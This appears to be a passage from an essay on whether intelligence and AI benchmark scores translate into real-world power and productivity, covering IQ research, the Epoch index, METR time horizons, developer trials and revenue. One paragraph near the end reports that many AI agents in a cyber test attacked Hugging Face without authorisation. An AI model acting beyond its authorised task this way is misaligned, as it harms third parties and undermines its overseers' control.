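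Jones stresses that his claims are about averages and that almost every case is an exception. His mechanisms are plausible, but comparisons between countries can't establish how much of the sixfold difference those mechanisms explain.

Vinding puts even more weight on society, arguing that world GDP is a much better guide than IQ to what a randomly chosen person can achieve. This is convincing when we compare centuries, since a person of average ability today can cross an ocean in a day, which no genius could do in 1700. But GDP can't explain why one person achieves more than another in the same society, or which is more likely to invent something that makes everyone richer.

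### Minds far outside the human range

About 99.7% of people have IQs between 55 and 145, and all the studies of individuals compare people within roughly this range. Even SMPY, which includes some of the most able people ever tested, extends only a little beyond it.

Advocates of an intelligence explosion can reply that this is another case of range restriction. A correlation depends partly on how much the people in a study differ. If each current standard deviation of ability still added 0.3 standard deviations to the outcome, and everything else varied as it does now, then making the standard deviation of ability ten times as large would raise the correlation from 0.3 to about 0.95. Ability would then account for 91% of the variation in the outcome. So ability could correlate weakly with achievement among humans and still explain almost all the difference in achievement between minds that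 differ much more in ability, as it seems to between humans and chimpanzees.

This shows only what would follow if each step in ability continued to be worth as much. Human data can't confirm that it would, because a line that is straight between IQs of 55 and 145 could get steeper or level off beyond that range. Which happens probably depends on the task. Extra ability would soon stop improving a detailed weather forecast for a year ahead, but it might help with designing computer chips for much longer.

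Many of the outcomes are relative too. Only 1% of people can be in the top 1% of earners, however able everyone becomes. Some of the income that goes with a high IQ may come from beating other candidates to a good job, which adds little to what society produces. If so, the human studies overstate how much a more intelligent population would gain in total. But the studies would understate that gain if people also benefit from one another's ability, as Jones thinks.

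People in these studies also share many abilities that IQ tests don't measure, such as remembering what they did last week, learning from a single embarrassing mistake and noticing when a colleague is angry. Because nearly everyone has them, these abilities hardly affect the correlations, however much they contribute to success. So we can't infer from studies of people what a mind would achieve if it scored far above any person on the tests but lacked some of these abilities.

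## Whether AI test scores predict what AI systems achieve

Rising test scores would matter less if problem-solving ability did little to help an AI system achieve anything. The people who get most of what they want aren't usually the best at solving problems. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that, by that definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

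### Intelligence and power

If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, Patel doubts that it brings much power, since physicists don't run the world. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they isolate and reward strategic reasoning, while power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to work together. Developers make AI systems smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, and Patel thinks skill at those tasks isn't very strongly correlated with power. He accepts that a digital mind could also have a politician's skills.

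The example of Trump is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition than it seems, because their formula scores every agent in the same environments. Starting with an army or a fortune therefore doesn't raise an agent's score. To compare a president with a physicist, we would have to know how each would do from many different starting points.

The most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but this also doesn't show that intelligence contributes little to power. Exceptionally able people are so rare that they would make up few of the most successful even if ability helped them a great deal. One of Patel's readers makes a similar point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president.

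A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay objects that technical and social skills needn't be separate in machines, as they are in people. One AI could have a great physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people, and run thousands of cooperating copies of itself. That may be possible, but a high coding score isn't evidence that a system has both kinds of skill. Patel also expects groups to matter more than individuals. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped make Britain powerful. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete others through ordinary commerce, without any single AI outthinking everyone.

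In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power, and reject the idea that "superintelligence" would make human labour superfluous. Kapoor argues on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems gain real-world power only through the choices of people and institutions. His claim describes most uses of AI today, but it is partly a prediction about what people will choose. If companies find it profitable to hand more decisions to AI systems, those systems could gain power without seizing it.

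### What more intelligence adds

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence. In economics, marginal returns are the extra output from one more unit of labour, land or capital. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

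He lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. Cells, for example, take time to grow, and particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. He expects intelligence to find ways around some of these limits over time. An AI might speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to replace some experiments on live animals with experiments on cells in a dish.

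Amodei thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He guesses that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. He also thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. If these discoveries accounted for half of progress and became ten times as frequent, while the other half continued at its old pace, biology would advance 5.5 times as fast. He expects a larger effect because he thinks most other progress follows from these discoveries. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system known since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for anyone to realise it could edit genes.

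He also argues that skill must matter because the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. But an early success also brings money, staff and reputation, which make the next one more likely. That makes the delay with CRISPR better evidence that a lack of ideas limited progress.

Chollet expects increases in intelligence to bring diminishing returns. In posts that Noahpinion quotes, he describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and compares increasing it to making a ball rounder. Eventually the ball is so round that further improvement makes little difference. He accepts that individual people haven't reached this bound. A limit on how efficiently a mind can learn seems plausible, but a mind at that limit could still achieve more by working faster or gathering more data.

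Amodei forecasts AI's capability and its economic results separately. According to Fortune (2026), he is confident that an AI data centre will soon be like a "country of geniuses", but less certain when the revenue will follow. Even a slight miscalculation could ruin Anthropic, so he has kept its spending plans more cautious than those of the largest technology companies.

### Two measures of AI capability

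The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. At its release it combined nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. No single benchmark could compare models over a long period, because old models score close to zero on hard tests and new models get nearly full marks on easy ones.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. If a model has capability $C$ and a benchmark has difficulty $D$, the model's expected score is

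$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(C-D)}},$$

where $s$ determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of $C$, $D$ and $s$ that best fit all the known results. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and $s$ is 0.2. A model at 130 should score about 12%, one at 140 50%, one at 150 88% and one at 160 98%. The first ten-point gain adds 38 percentage points to the benchmark score and the last adds only 10, but both count as ten points on the index because of the choice of curve. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) compares this to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 needn't be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. So a steady rise in the index doesn't mean ability is rising steadily, although a model with a much higher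 index score will probably do better on most of the benchmarks.

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests a model on the same tasks. The model's success rate usually falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a fitted curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time, where length means how long the task takes skilled people, not how long the model works on it.

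In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

A model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours, which doesn't mean that it can replace someone for two working days. If the odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, the model would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. A 50% success rate may be enough for a mathematician who can check each attempt, but not for a company that wants to send out invoices without checking them.

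### Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

Epoch AI's index is based on the assumption that one number can summarise a model reasonably well. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, so models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

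But these correlations might exist mainly because newer models are better at everything. Among children aged 4 to 16, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated because both increase with age, but the correlation would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* includes a similar warning about benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates, such as METR's time horizon.

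Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, tried to separate the two explanations by analyzing 96 model configurations (models at particular settings) on twelve benchmarks. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and release date alone accounted for about half the variation in models' scores on that factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this fall is so uncertain that the data are compatible with no fall at all.

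In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) made a comparable adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So models released at the same time, or of similar size, probably differ in some general ability, but less than one would infer from the raw figures.

The other factors are harder to identify. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller second pattern of borderline significance, in which models were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and mathematics. Krakauer found that the main factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four later ones, most of them released after companies began training models to reason at length. Krakauer acknowledges that four models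 are too few to establish a trend, but if the fall is real, AI systems may be getting more specialised as they improve.

A general factor doesn't show that improving one skill improves the others. Laboratories have tried to make models better at nearly all these tasks at once, which would produce correlated scores even if the skills had nothing in common. A self-improvement loop that trained only on programming might therefore raise a model's programming scores without improving its other scores.

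Zhu also asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything different from academic ones. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation on these economic benchmarks, and a three-factor representation predicted 81%, though some other prediction methods did worse with the extra factors. The economic benchmarks didn't form a separate factor by the rule Zhu set in advance, so they rank models in much the same order as the other tests. However, Zhu was predicting test scores from other test scores, and a model could do well on all of them and still be of little use at work.

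### How scores compare with results

Even two tests of paid work can give very different impressions of the same model. For OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals compare the model's output with an expert's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

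In the first results from both tests, published in autumn 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat the expert on about 39% of GDPval tasks but produced acceptable work on only 1.7% of the freelance projects. The GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and took experts about seven hours on average. The freelance projects took people about 29 hours on average and often required several kinds of file that had to fit together. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat experts on about 71% of GDPval tasks. Newer models have since been tested on both, so the early results don't measure what current systems can do, but they show that a system's score on self-contained tasks may be a poor predictor of how well it does on whole projects.

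METR tested the effect of AI on real work more directly in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which did well on programming benchmarks at the time.

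METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025 and published early results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, while newly recruited developers took 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with a small slowdown. But many developers left tasks out of the study because they no longer wanted to do them without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the results understate its benefit. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026 but that the trial couldn't reliably measure by how much.

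Studies that count output find larger effects, but these depend on what the researchers count. Authored pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, reached 2.09 times their baseline in a study by He and colleagues (July 2026). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports no corresponding rise in downloads.

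A pull request can fix a serious fault or correct a spelling mistake, so doubling the number of pull requests may not double the value of the work. A release is closer to something people can use, and downloads are some evidence that people want it. In these studies, the estimated effect gets smaller as the measure gets closer to what users care about.

### Where capability carried over

In mathematics, by contrast, the answer to a hard problem may itself be a useful result. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though Epoch's corrections changed the test slightly in between. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many including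 proofs that a computer can check. The Next Web reports OpenAI's warning that results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians will need much longer to decide how many of the results are important, because a proof checker can't measure importance.

Tests of hacking also resemble the real activity, because an attack on a computer either works or doesn't. METR (August 2026) investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test in July. About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The incident is a difficult case for the view that AI gets power only when people decide to grant it, because people had given the agents computers and a task, but nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face.

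AI companies' revenue growth is evidence that customers value more capable systems. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. By the end of July 2026, its annualised revenue was over $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters (August 2026).

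Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because customers risk their own money. But it measures what people will pay for AI, which may differ from how much AI adds to their output. A company might pay for coding agents and produce three times as much code, but release only slightly more software. Revenue also depends on marketing, prices and how many customers have heard of the product, so we can't attribute all of its growth to better models.

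### Why scores and results come apart

A system can score well and achieve little for three quite different reasons, which have different implications for recursive self-improvement.

| Cause of the gap | Evidence for it | What would reduce the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss skills that the work needs | The system does poor work even when users give it everything it needs | Training on the missing skills |
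| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Some organisations get far more than others from the same system | Time and changes to how people work |
| Something other than intelligence is scarce | Results barely improve even when the system does its part perfectly | More of the scarce thing, such as experiments |

METR found evidence of missing skills when it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from projects in its developer trial. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the projects to use, typically because it lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or wasn't good enough. In March 2026, METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Those solutions came from older agents, but they show that a score can overstate the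 amount of usable work.

The time horizon may have a related problem. When METR studied tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An hour of work for a newcomer might therefore take an expert only 3 to 12 minutes. That could help explain why a model with a horizon of about an hour didn't speed up developers who knew their projects well.

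Slow adoption can't explain these results, because METR had already put the models to work. It better explains differences between companies. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method from its development into products and its spread through society. A language model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product, and adoption starts when individuals use it to make simple apps. Organisations may then take much longer to adapt. Jotwell, summarising the argument, points out that buying more chips can't speed up these later stages much.

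Amodei accepts that adoption takes time, but expects it to be much faster than for any earlier technology. In the interview, Patel objects that "diffusion is cope", an excuse for what the models can't do. He argues that an AI can read a company's documents in minutes, and that a company that likes one copy can hire as many more as it wants. Companies hire people all the time, though people have neither advantage, so he thinks companies would adopt AI quickly if it could do the same work. Amodei answers that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is easy to set up, yet large companies start using it many months later than start-ups because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it.

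Patel's argument is a good reason not to blame every disappointing result on slow adoption. But a company that hires an accountant already has a desk, a contract and rules for accountants, and it may have no equivalent for an AI that can act on its own. Unreliable AI and slow adoption could also both limit results at the same company. If a system is unreliable at some tasks, the company's lawyers might become cautious and delay its use even for tasks it does reliably enough.

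Scarce inputs might partly explain why releases increased less than coding. Suppose every release requires coding followed by other work, such as deciding what to build and checking it with users, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding gets 2.8 times as fast and releases become 1.3 times as frequent, coding must have taken up about 36% of the original time. Even infinitely fast coding would increase releases by only about 56% over the original rate. Demirer and his co-authors' figures don't establish that this happened, because some of the extra code may have been useless. But if this did happen, a better programming model would add little until something also sped up the other work.

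More intelligence might speed up that work too. An AI could choose better features, or find faults before any user saw them. But it couldn't give people more time to try new software, so ten times as many apps might barely change total downloads. A drug company faces a similar limit when it must wait several years to learn whether a treatment prevents a slowly developing disease.

A self-improvement loop could remove the first cause of the gap if it had feedback that identified the missing skills, such as maintainers' reasons for rejecting code. It could reduce the second by producing systems that are more reliable and easier to use, although people would still decide when to trust them. It would have the least effect on the third. A laboratory could replace its model with a much better one every month during a five-year drug trial and still have to wait for the same patients' results.
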